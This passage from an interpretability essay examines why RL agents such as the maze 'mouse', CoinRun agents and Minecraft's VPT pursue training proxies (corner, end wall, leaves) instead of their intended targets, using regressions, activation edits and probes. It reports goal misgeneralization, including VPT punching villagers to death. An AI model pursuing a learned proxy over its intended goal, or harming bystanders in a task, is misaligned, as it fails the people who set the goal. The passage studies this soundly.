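To find out how far the layout of a maze determines the mouse's choice, Mini and colleagues applied logistic regression to their 5,239 mazes. This method gives each feature of the maze a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese})=\sigma(b+w_1d_{\text{corner}}+w_2d_{\text{path}}+w_3d_{\text{line}}).$$

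Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the coin probe, and $b$ is a constant. The term $d_{\text{corner}}$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $d_{\text{path}}$ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and $d_{\text{line}}$ is the straight-line distance between them.

Mini and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, predicted the outcome in the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. On average, 82.4% of the predictions were right. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, so predicting from the three distances removes more than a third of the errors. No method could predict every outcome, because the mouse picks each move at random from the actor's probabilities.

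All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of the distances increases. The distance from the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances lowers accuracy by less than one point. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese near the corner. In another, it won't make even a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

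Mini and colleagues compared thirteen networks, trained with cheese scattered over areas from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. The weights for corner distance and path length were negative in all thirteen, so even training on the largest area evidently didn't remove the effect of the corner.

### An odd effect of straight-line distance

The mouse has to follow the corridors, so the straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter. Cheese two squares away behind a wall may be twenty steps away. Training discounts reward for every step of delay, so an optimal agent would consider only the number of steps. The image shows the whole maze, so the cheese is visible at any distance, unlike a coin in CoinRun.

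The effect of straight-line distance may not be real. Straight-line distance and path length are strongly correlated (0.886), so a regression has trouble separating their effects. In a second set of 10,000 mazes, adding straight-line distance didn't improve some of the regressions. Its weight was negative in nine of the thirteen networks, zero in three and slightly positive in one. Even for the n = 5 network, the published weight is −0.516 in the regression with three distances but +0.523 in one with six, although Mini and colleagues report that its sign never changed.

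The researchers are more confident about path length. In their example, two mazes had the same straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese and to the corner, but the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze where the path to it was longer.

If the straight-line effect is real, it could still be perceptual or motivational. The perceptual explanation is that the cheese signal fades as it passes through the network. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short way across the image, and walls don't block it. In the last of these layers, the channels that indicate a direction have high values only around the mouse. A signal from the cheese therefore has to reach the mouse's position, and it may arrive weaker from farther away.

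On a motivational reading, the mouse registers the cheese but gives it less weight. The cheese was always near the corner in training, so the choices that decided whether the mouse got it often came in the last few squares. The mouse may therefore have learned to pursue cheese mainly when it is close. Mini and colleagues had predicted this effect from shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent several drives, each active in situations like those where it led to reward.

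The network's design limits how much a failure to perceive the cheese could explain. According to Mini and colleagues, cheese in the middle of the image can affect only a 10 × 10 block of each 16 × 16 channel at the layer they studied. Each activation in that layer depends only on a window that extends roughly eight squares in each direction. The spot that marks the cheese in channel 55 must therefore be equally strong whether the mouse is ten or twenty squares away, and it cannot weaken with distance from the corner once the corner is outside the window. Whatever makes very distant cheese less attractive must happen after the network has registered the cheese.

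One reader of the original post was surprised that distance from the corner matters, since convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. Turner answered that the same reasoning would make it surprising that the mouse heads for the top right at all. The dense layers have separate weights for each position, so they could amplify signals from near the corner.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also found a way to make the mouse ignore cheese that it would otherwise have fetched. With the mouse at the start of a maze, they ran the network once with the cheese present and once without it. Subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese gave them that maze's cheese vector, a list of 32,768 numbers. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step:

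$$a'=a-(a_{\text{cheese}}-a_{\text{no cheese}}).$$

Suppose a layer's three activations are (2, 5, 1) with the cheese and (2, 1, 1) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (0, 4, 0). If the activations are (3, 5, 0) after the mouse moves, subtracting this vector changes them to (3, 1, 0). This removes the cheese's effect on the second activation and leaves the other two unchanged.

Over 100 mazes, the edit reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. When Mini and colleagues instead added random numbers of about the same size, the mouse's behaviour became incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work merely by disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on cheese-seeking.

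The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was in nearly the same place, usually within two squares in each direction. The vector from the maze with seed 0 did nothing in seed 3, but it made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls from seed 0 but has its cheese in the same position.

### Hidden cheese or lost interest?

Adding the vector did not make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, and a vector from one maze did not work in every other maze. Both results count against the idea that the vector carries a general desire for cheese. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from registering cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then do little, because the network already registers the cheese there.

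If Grietzer is right, subtracting the vector should have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the maze. The mouse did behave the same way in both cases in the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, but not in a few others, such as seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a useful but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

The matches are less informative than they seem. When the mouse is at the start, subtracting the vector necessarily gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that this may not hold once the mouse has moved. But at this layer, the mouse's position can change the cheese's effect only on activations whose window contains both the mouse and the cheese. If the two are more than about sixteen squares apart horizontally or vertically, both at the start and after the move, subtracting the vector must still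 be equivalent to deleting the cheese, so the comparison tests Grietzer's idea only at closer range.

Even a perfect match at close range would not settle the question, because an agent that doesn't perceive the cheese would behave the same way as one that perceives it but is indifferent to it. The vector's failure to transfer is evidence against a general desire for cheese, but it is compatible with an attraction to one particular place.

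A commenter on the original post was fairly sure that the mouse stops seeing the cheese, and suggested a way to find where in the network this happens. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would erase it from the image. The same subtraction should work in later layers as long as the network is mostly decoding the image, and should stop working where the network has begun to plan its moves. Mini and colleagues' published results come from one layer, so they can't show where that change happens.

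### Is channel 55 a belief or a motive?

A similar dispute arose in the same discussion over channel 55, which Mini and colleagues had described as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. Another reader thought it at least as likely that the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief, while what the agent wants could stay the same.

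Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to an area of the maze, which changes with the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He also argued that any motive must ultimately consist of operations that aren't motives themselves. If so, an operation that only registers the cheese's position could still be part of a motive.

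The reader accepted this but still saw a practical difference. If an agent is smart and makes complicated plans, editing its beliefs won't reliably control what kind of thing it does, while editing its values might. A burglar and a night watchman who are told that the safe is in the cellar will both go there, but they will do very different things. Turner agreed that such edits probably wouldn't be a practical way to control an advanced AI. He was more interested in how training builds motives.

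Grietzer gave a different reason for treating the channels as part of the motivation. Channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the position of the cheese, but each seems to act as a perceptual gate that starts a different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The localized effect of channel 42 fits this account, as does evidence from integrated gradients that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. If the channels encoded a single belief used by every later computation, there would be no obvious need for several versions with different uses.

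This agent makes the dispute hard to settle because it has only one known use for the cheese's position. A better test would be to train a similar network to approach cheese in mazes with one background colour and avoid it in mazes with another. A channel that marked the cheese equally strongly in both would be more like a belief, while one that marked it only in mazes where the network was trained to approach it would be more like a motive. A network with either kind of channel has registered the cheese, so neither answer would make the failure perceptual.

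### Channels that point to the corner

The researcher who found the direction channels in the last convolutional layer first compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first and right in the second. The activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Further comparisons revealed channels that seemed to represent right, left or down.

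When channel 73, for example, was high at the fork, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, whether or not the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Right was the way to the cheese in 98% of these mazes when the cheese was in those squares, but in only 33% when it was elsewhere. In the other 67%, right was the way to the corner.

The final layers therefore respond to the channel the same way wherever the cheese is, and the mistake happens before the signal reaches them. The size of the change is less certain, because forks tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

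The researcher's hypothesis is that many components each push for a particular move, and that the last layers add up the pushes. If those towards the cheese have the larger total, the mouse goes to the cheese, and otherwise it goes to the corner. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{turns towards cheese})=\sigma(c-k),$$

where $c$ is the total push towards the cheese and $k$ is the total push towards the corner.

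The cheese-vector results give rough sizes for $c$ and $k$. If subtracting the vector reduces $c$ to zero, the resulting probability of 0.03 implies that $k$ is about 3.5, and the original probability of 0.81 implies that $c$ is about 4.9. These numbers are only illustrative, because the probabilities are medians over many mazes. If the cheese lies farther away and $c$ is only 2.5, the mouse turns towards it with a probability of $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$. It usually walks past, even though the cheese makes that turn nine times as likely as it would be in a maze without cheese.

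Deleting the cheese from mazes where the mouse usually walks past it would test whether the cheese influences the actor, as it would for the fixed-square network. If the mouse became even less likely to take the branch where the cheese had been, the cheese must have been influencing the actor, but less strongly than the corner did.

Mini and colleagues also changed the push towards the corner. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached higher into the top right, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, as we'd expect if the two pushes were largely separate. But subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, which simply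 adding the two pushes together doesn't explain.

"The corner" also only roughly describes what competes with the cheese. In seed 0, the mouse settles well below the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and Mini and colleagues found other mazes where it also stops short. They first dismissed these cases as exceptions but later concluded that the agent's goals are richer than getting cheese and going to the top right.

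### Cheese that lights up while the mouse walks away

Trim and Grayston used saliency maps of individual mazes to examine the competition between the cheese and the corner. In a maze without cheese, their agent moved up with more than 80% probability. To check whether it simply tended to move up regardless of the route, they built a maze where the path to the corner began with a step left. The agent went left with 96% probability, so it was evidently following a route.

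They then put the cheese at the bottom left. The saliency map lit up around the mouse and over a broad area in the top-right corner, but only faintly at the cheese. The agent gave 69% probability to moving right. In another maze, where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, the map was bright near the cheese, yet the mouse moved away from it towards the top right.

Trim and Grayston tested whether the agent goes to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, it should turn towards the cheese after reaching the corner. When they placed the mouse in the corner, the agent gave about 51% probability to moving down and less than 10% to moving left, towards the cheese. This explanation therefore fails, at least in that maze.

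The bright cheese is less puzzling if the cheese and the corner have opposite effects on the agent's move, because a part of the image can matter to a move by making it less likely. If the agent would have moved right with 95% probability in the same maze without cheese, and the cheese reduced this to 70%, a bright patch on the cheese would be correct even though the mouse still went right. The same deletion test could show whether this happened. Trim and Grayston's maps cover only a few mazes. If they come from the fixed-square network, the faint cheese in the other maze may be typical of a network that largely ignores cheese.

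### Seeing the cheese but not finding the way

The mouse might also register the cheese and be disposed to go there, but fail to work out the route. This would explain why it is less likely to go to the cheese when the path is long. A general weakness at long routes can't be the whole explanation, because the mouse reaches the corner from the opposite end of large mazes. But all its training routes ended in the corner region, so it may have learned to find its way only to places in that region.

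A network that pushes boxes onto target squares in Sokoban shows how a route can grow out of the positions of objects. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this computation. Unlike the maze network, theirs has a memory, and it runs its three main layers three times before each move. It works roughly as follows:

1. Filters near the input respond to boxes, targets and the character, and activate the squares next to them in "path channels". Each of these channels stands for a direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there.
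2. Other filters extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue straight ahead more readily than they turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path and can spread back along it until the path disappears.
4. Where two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other. The stronger one soon silences the weaker one.
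5. A further set of channels picks out the next move at the character's own square and passes it to the output.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. It fell by 10.5 points when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 points when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. Editing the box channels made the network take a different move that the researchers chose 86.3% of the time, and editing the channels for the next move did so up to 99.7% of the time. The researchers also built a level with two equally good paths for a box. Normally one path quickly suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the two directions' channels.

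The Sokoban network is also a reason to be cautious about the word "motivational". It received a small penalty for each step during training, and it generally prefers short paths. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels don't record how long a path is. The agent usually takes a short path because that path connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who watched only its moves might wrongly conclude that it valued short paths more highly. The mouse's reluctance to walk far for cheese could have a similar cause, although its network isn't recurrent and would have to extend any path from one layer to the next.

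The length of path that such a network can sustain also depends on the strength of its connections. The Sokoban network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. If the maze network also builds its routes outwards from the cheese, a similar adjustment might make the mouse fetch cheese that it now walks past, without changing how strongly it registers the cheese or how much it favours the corner.

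Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of the layers between channel 55 and the direction channels in the maze network's last convolutional layer. To find out where the cheese loses its influence, researchers could record those layers with and without the cheese in mazes where the mouse walks past it. If the difference between the recordings spreads from the cheese along the corridors but stops short of the fork, the network has failed to find the route. If the difference reaches the fork and a stronger signal for the corner then suppresses it, the failure is motivational in the fullest sense, because the network has both registered the cheese and computed a route to it.

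## Why does training give some agents a better target detector than others?

An agent tends to develop a good target detector when it needs one to earn its reward. If the coin always lies beside the end wall, the critic can rely on the wall and the actor can run right. Training then puts little pressure on the agent to develop or keep a separate coin detector. Moving the target during training removes this shortcut, and even a little movement made CoinRun agents much better at collecting misplaced coins. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from better detection.

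### How the wall can crowd out the coin

A made-up critic with two inputs shows how this can happen. At the end of a level, the coin produces a signal of strength $s_c$ and the wall a signal of strength $s_w$. The critic multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

$$V=u_cs_c+u_ws_w.$$

The correct estimate is 1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and the strength of its signal:

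$$\Delta u_c=\eta(1-V)s_c,\qquad \Delta u_w=\eta(1-V)s_w,$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. The weights therefore stay in the ratio $s_c:s_w$, and their contributions to the estimate stay in the ratio $s_c^2:s_w^2$. If the wall, which is much bigger than the coin, produces a signal three times as strong, it ends up supplying 90% of the estimate and the coin 10%. The error is then zero, and the weights stop changing.

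The layers that produce the coin signal receive an even smaller gradient to strengthen it. This gradient is proportional to $(1-V)u_c$, so it is small while the coin's weight $u_c$ is small and falls to zero when the error $1-V$ does. If later training happens to weaken the coin signal, a slightly larger weight on the wall compensates.

Now suppose that a share $p$ of the levels have the coin away from the end wall. Each of these levels shows the critic one image of the coin without the wall, where the correct value estimate is 1, and one of the wall without the coin, where it is 0. Only a critic that gives all the credit to the coin estimates every image correctly, and learning to do this may take a long time. If the two signals are equally strong and each ordinary level contributes one image of the coin beside the wall, the critic learns the sum of the two weights at a rate proportional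 to $2-p$ and their difference at a rate proportional to $p$. The sum is the value it assigns to the coin and wall together, and the difference is how much more credit it gives the coin than the wall. With $p=0.02$, it learns the sum 99 times as fast as the difference.

Real networks aren't this simple, so the figure of 99 is only illustrative. But it shows how a few exceptions can determine what a network learns if training lasts long enough.

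### What happened when the target moved during training

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Altering just 2% of the levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents run past misplaced coins far less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers also measured how often each agent died or got stuck, which matters because an agent that dies early can't run past the coin to the end of the level.

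Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level but kept it near the end. When they spread the coins over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coins seem to have had only three horizontal positions: 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along. They tested each agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten training runs.

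Three positions were enough because the image in CoinRun is a window centred on the character. A coin 80% of the way along a level therefore looks much like one 30% of the way along. Once an agent can detect coins away from the end wall, it has little new to learn about coins earlier in the level.

Maze agents needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained them with the cheese placed at random in a top-right region ranging from 1 × 1 to 16 × 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

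This difference could come from the layout of the levels rather than the detectors. An agent trained with coins near the end can learn to run right until a coin appears and then fetch it. This rule works wherever the coin is, because the character starts on the far left and every coin lies ahead. A mouse can learn to head for the top right until the cheese is close and then fetch it. If the cheese is at the bottom left, this rule takes the mouse away from it, so the mouse could do worse than the CoinRun agent even with an excellent cheese detector.

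### A better detector or better use of the same one?

Several changes inside a network could make an agent collect more misplaced coins. Say it turns towards a coin with probability $\sigma(gc-k)$, where $c$ is the response of its coin detector, $g$ is the weight that the actor gives this response and $k$ is the push to the right. These numbers are invented:

| Change | $c$ | $g$ | $k$ | Turns towards the coin |
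|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Stronger detector | 4 | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| More weight on the detector | 1 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| No push to the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |

Someone who counted coins would see the same improvement in all three cases. The ACE agent's rapid improvement is ambiguous for the same reason.

Probes located the cheese better in the maze network trained with cheese placed across a 15 × 15 region than in the one trained with cheese on a fixed square, and the network trained with a 5 × 5 region has channels that track the cheese. Varying the cheese's position probably improves the detector, although these results come from single networks. In CoinRun, researchers could test whether variation has the same effect by pasting a coin into the same images for agents trained with 0%, 2% and larger shares of randomly placed coins, then comparing the detectors'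 responses and the changes in the agents' action probabilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed a more general link between varied training and recognisable detectors. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually learns features humans can interpret at a given level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and they found clear features at the level of objects.

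They argue that a feature has to be fairly general before it makes sense to a human, and that training doesn't push a network to develop general features if it can memorise the training levels instead. They don't think variation is strictly sufficient, because the features must also be relevant to the task.

To test the idea, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two networks for each value. Two researchers independently judged whether eight features from each network consistently focused on the same objects and had attributions that made sense. The table shows averages over the two networks, and the interpretability scores are also averaged over the two researchers.

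| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so those trained on few levels must have relied partly on memory. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The network's features also focused on irrelevant background objects.

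Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and the ratings mainly illustrative. The judging was noisy, with the four ratings for networks trained on 100 levels ranging from 4% to 53%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from the shape of the critic's estimates. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it.

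Even if the hypothesis is right, adding ordinary levels does not vary where the coin lies relative to the end wall. A hundred thousand such levels contain a hundred thousand layouts, but the coin is beside the wall in every one. A feature that detected only coins beside walls would focus consistently on coins and have sensible attributions, so the judges would have counted it as interpretable. If the hypothesis extends to coin placement, a coin detector independent of the wall should emerge as training separates the two more often. The placement experiments fit this prediction, but confirming it would require measurements from inside the networks.

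### Detecting the wrong thing

An agent can also miss its target because its detector responds to something else. The agent still pursues the target, but it mistakes another object for it and goes to that object instead. Training can produce such a detector in much the same way as it produces a coin detector that depends on the wall. The detector can rely on any feature that picks out the target in training, even one that picks out other things elsewhere.

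Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its location. When they then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The obvious interpretation is that the agent's choice depends more on colour than on shape.

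In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents, tested them on more than 10 million episodes, and traced much of this apparent preference to a more arbitrary cause. They first found that shrinking the game to 64 × 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The red line may therefore have been missing from the agent's image in some of the original tests. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. The first agent they trained in this version still preferred the gem, so invisible lines can't be the whole explanation.

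The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour channel:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent might learn to find the yellow line using only the green channel. When it has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it goes for the gem because the red line doesn't show up in that channel, so it appears to prefer colour. When it has to choose between the gem and a green line, both are equally bright in the green channel, and it may go for the line because the shape is familiar. It then appears to prefer shape, although its detector hasn't changed.

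Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the networks' initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The researchers suspected that the textured backgrounds caused the difference between the red-line and green-line results, because the textures are brighter in some color channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two line colors were much more alike.

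On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, with an $R^2$ of 0.56. The choice of colour channel therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered more to it.

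Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Such rare cases are a reason to test a CoinRun result on several training runs, since a coin detector found in one network may be missing from another. The researchers also warn that their simple mazes may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful general features, and that more complex agents might have a real preference for colour or shape.

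Their evidence is entirely behavioural. Setting one colour channel of an object to zero and watching the activations would test the explanation more directly.

### A villager under the leaves

A larger agent seems to have made a similar mistake in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials from a world made of blocks. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues studied this agent, VPT, in *Interpretability in Action* (2024). VPT is a network with 250 million parameters. Its developers first trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. It nearly always begins by walking to the nearest tree and punching the trunk to get wood.

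Jucys and colleagues found that VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves but stopped when the villagers ran away. The researchers therefore replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager in brown clothes and held the villager in place with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

With one such villager on the left and another on the right, VPT went to each about half the time in roughly 100 runs. In several runs it ignored both and ran to real trees farther away, and once it turned around and walked away. VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so a few runs would have been a poor guide to what it usually does.

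The researchers also changed the network and its outputs:

- Setting any single output of the attention layers to zero changed the probability of an attack only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack. They tried all 8,192 outputs at each of the 300 time steps in a recorded episode.
- Allowing an attack only when its probability was at least 99% stopped VPT from attacking the villager in a preliminary trial. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass.
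- Recording one layer's activations in front of a tree, subtracting those from an empty field and adding three times the difference made VPT punch the air. Subtracting the same amount instead stopped it from punching a tree right in front of it. The positive edit also ruined its ability to do other tasks.

The 99% rule suggests that VPT usually gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a tree, for which the probability often exceeds 99.99%. If so, the network distinguished the two, though not well enough. The steering experiment shows that the difference in activations between a tree and a field affects attacks, but not that a villager produces the same activations as a tree. Researchers could check this by measuring how far the villager moves the activations along the direction from field to tree.

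Jucys and colleagues' pictures of the network are also inconclusive. The villager and the tree were not clearly separate in a picture of the fifth convolutional layer, but compressing the layer's channels into three colours could have hidden the difference. Saliency maps were slightly brighter on a real tree than on the villager. From a distance, they were brighter on a tree's leaves than on its trunk.

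VPT may therefore rely heavily on the leaves to identify a trunk, as an agent may rely on the wall to locate the coin. It might attack whatever stands where a trunk should be, without mistaking the villager's brown clothes for bark. Changing the clothes and removing the leaves, one at a time, would help distinguish these explanations. Jucys and colleagues stress that they examined only one trained network, and that another training run might produce an agent that doesn't attack villagers.

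### Do image classifiers lose the features they don't use?

Researchers have studied competition between features, like that between a wall and a coin, more thoroughly in image classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which they controlled the shape, texture and colour of an object. They trained two standard networks to classify the images, then used linear probes to test which features could still be read from the networks.

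When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be read almost perfectly from one trained network's layers, and shape much less well. In two of those layers, shape was harder to read than in an untrained network. When shape and texture were both perfect predictors, shape was easier to read after training. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before it.

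This is the closest parallel to a coin that always lies beside a wall, and it suggests that training can make an unused coin harder to detect than it was at the start. If the wall is easier to decode from an untrained CoinRun network than the coin is, that might also help to predict the outcome. The actor has an even easier shortcut, since running right by default requires no object detector.

A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen trained a smaller network on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, which depends on how the digits combine. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched only 80% of the time.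 Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and more powerful probes did little better.

Individual digits from an unused half were still readable about 80% of the time. The network had kept some information about the individual digits but not the useful combination of them. A CoinRun network could likewise retain information about patches of yellow without having a coin detector.

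### Recovering a feature by retraining the last layer

Other classifiers kept features that they seemed to ignore. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A network trained only on pictures whose background matched the bird classified just 38.4% of birds correctly in the worst group of mismatched test pictures. On a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, almost the same as that of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but a mismatched background often changed its answer.

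Kirichenko and colleagues then froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on pictures in which birds and backgrounds were equally mixed. On the standard version of the task, where 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The new layer can only reweight features that the frozen layers compute, so those layers must have already learned the bird features.

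These networks had an advantage over a CoinRun agent because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues provide a fairer comparison with networks trained from scratch. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. Both halves predicted the label in training. When they always agreed, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was 0% on the worst group of images whose halves disagreed.

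A new linear classifier recovered the harder feature well when the bottom half of the image showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but not when it showed a car or a truck. If the easy digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the classifier could recover all three features almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

That fits the finding that 2% of random coins greatly changed an agent's behaviour. It also suggests that a network could still represent a simple coin when the task never requires it, but might not represent a harder target. Hermann and Lampinen's findings are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who present their results as an answer to them, because training can make a feature harder to read but still leave it readable enough for a new last layer to use.

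#### What later studies changed

Retraining the last layer may leave some of the old shortcut in place. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) describes retraining the last layer of a skin lesion classifier. In the training images, coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. For lesions without patches, retraining raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64% to 86% but lowered it on harmless ones from 94% to 78%.

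The new layer kept some features that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. Le and colleagues based this finding on activation maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. A last layer can strengthen or weaken such a feature but can't separate its parts. If a CoinRun network has a feature that mixes the coin with the end wall, retraining the last layer might produce an agent that fetches coins in the open but abandons them when the wall is in view.

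The choice of images for retraining also matters. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied why the method sometimes helps even with unbalanced data. They found that it works mainly because the retraining data is better balanced than the original training data, either by design or through the weighting of examples. When the balance stayed the same, retraining did no better than ordinary training. Retraining a CoinRun agent's last layer on additional ordinary levels would therefore probably not help.

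A failed probe may be the probe's own fault. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that standard linear probes favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. The usual penalty on large weights amounts to

$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations in direction $j$, $v_j$ is how much the probe relies on that direction once all directions are on the same scale, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the wall's direction has a variance of 25 and the coin's has a variance of 1, relying on the coin costs 25 times as much. A probe trained on images where the two usually appear together may then read the wall, even though the coin is readable. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, removes this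 bias. It improved accuracy on several standard tests, though it can also amplify noise when there are few images.

### The same test for the coin

To apply this test to CoinRun, researchers would freeze the trunk of an agent that runs past coins, replace the actor's output layer and train the new layer on levels with coins in random places. They could train it to copy an expert's moves, so that a failure to explore wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to detect coins. They would also need to repeat the test with an untrained trunk for comparison, as with a probe.

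If the new actor collected coins much more often with the trained trunk than with the untrained one, the original agent must have been computing a usable coin signal and giving it too little weight. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer changes how much features contribute to the output, not how readable they are. The trunk would therefore still carry the wall signal, which could influence the new actor alongside the coin signal. A good test level would have the coin on the left and the end wall on the right, both visible at once.

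Trinh and colleagues trained a helper on altered levels from one agent's frozen penultimate layer, much as a new actor would be trained. The helper came to rely on ledges rather than coins, which suggests that a new last layer would probably recover little from that network. However, the helper was trained to decide when to ask for help, and a new actor's training would depend more directly on finding the coin.

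If retraining the last layer failed, researchers would next retrain the network from progressively earlier layers onward. If retraining from a middle layer worked, that would suggest that the coin signal exists there but fades before the output. But the more layers they retrain, the more likely the network is to learn a coin detector from scratch. If the untrained trunk improved just as quickly, that would show this had happened.

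## Can an agent prefer a proxy to something it does not see?

If preferring means comparing, an agent that cannot register the coin does not prefer anything to it. It can still have a goal and pursue it skilfully. The argument is short:

1. To prefer one thing to another, an agent must be able to register both.
2. A coin-blind agent cannot register the coin.
3. So a coin-blind agent does not prefer the wall to the coin.

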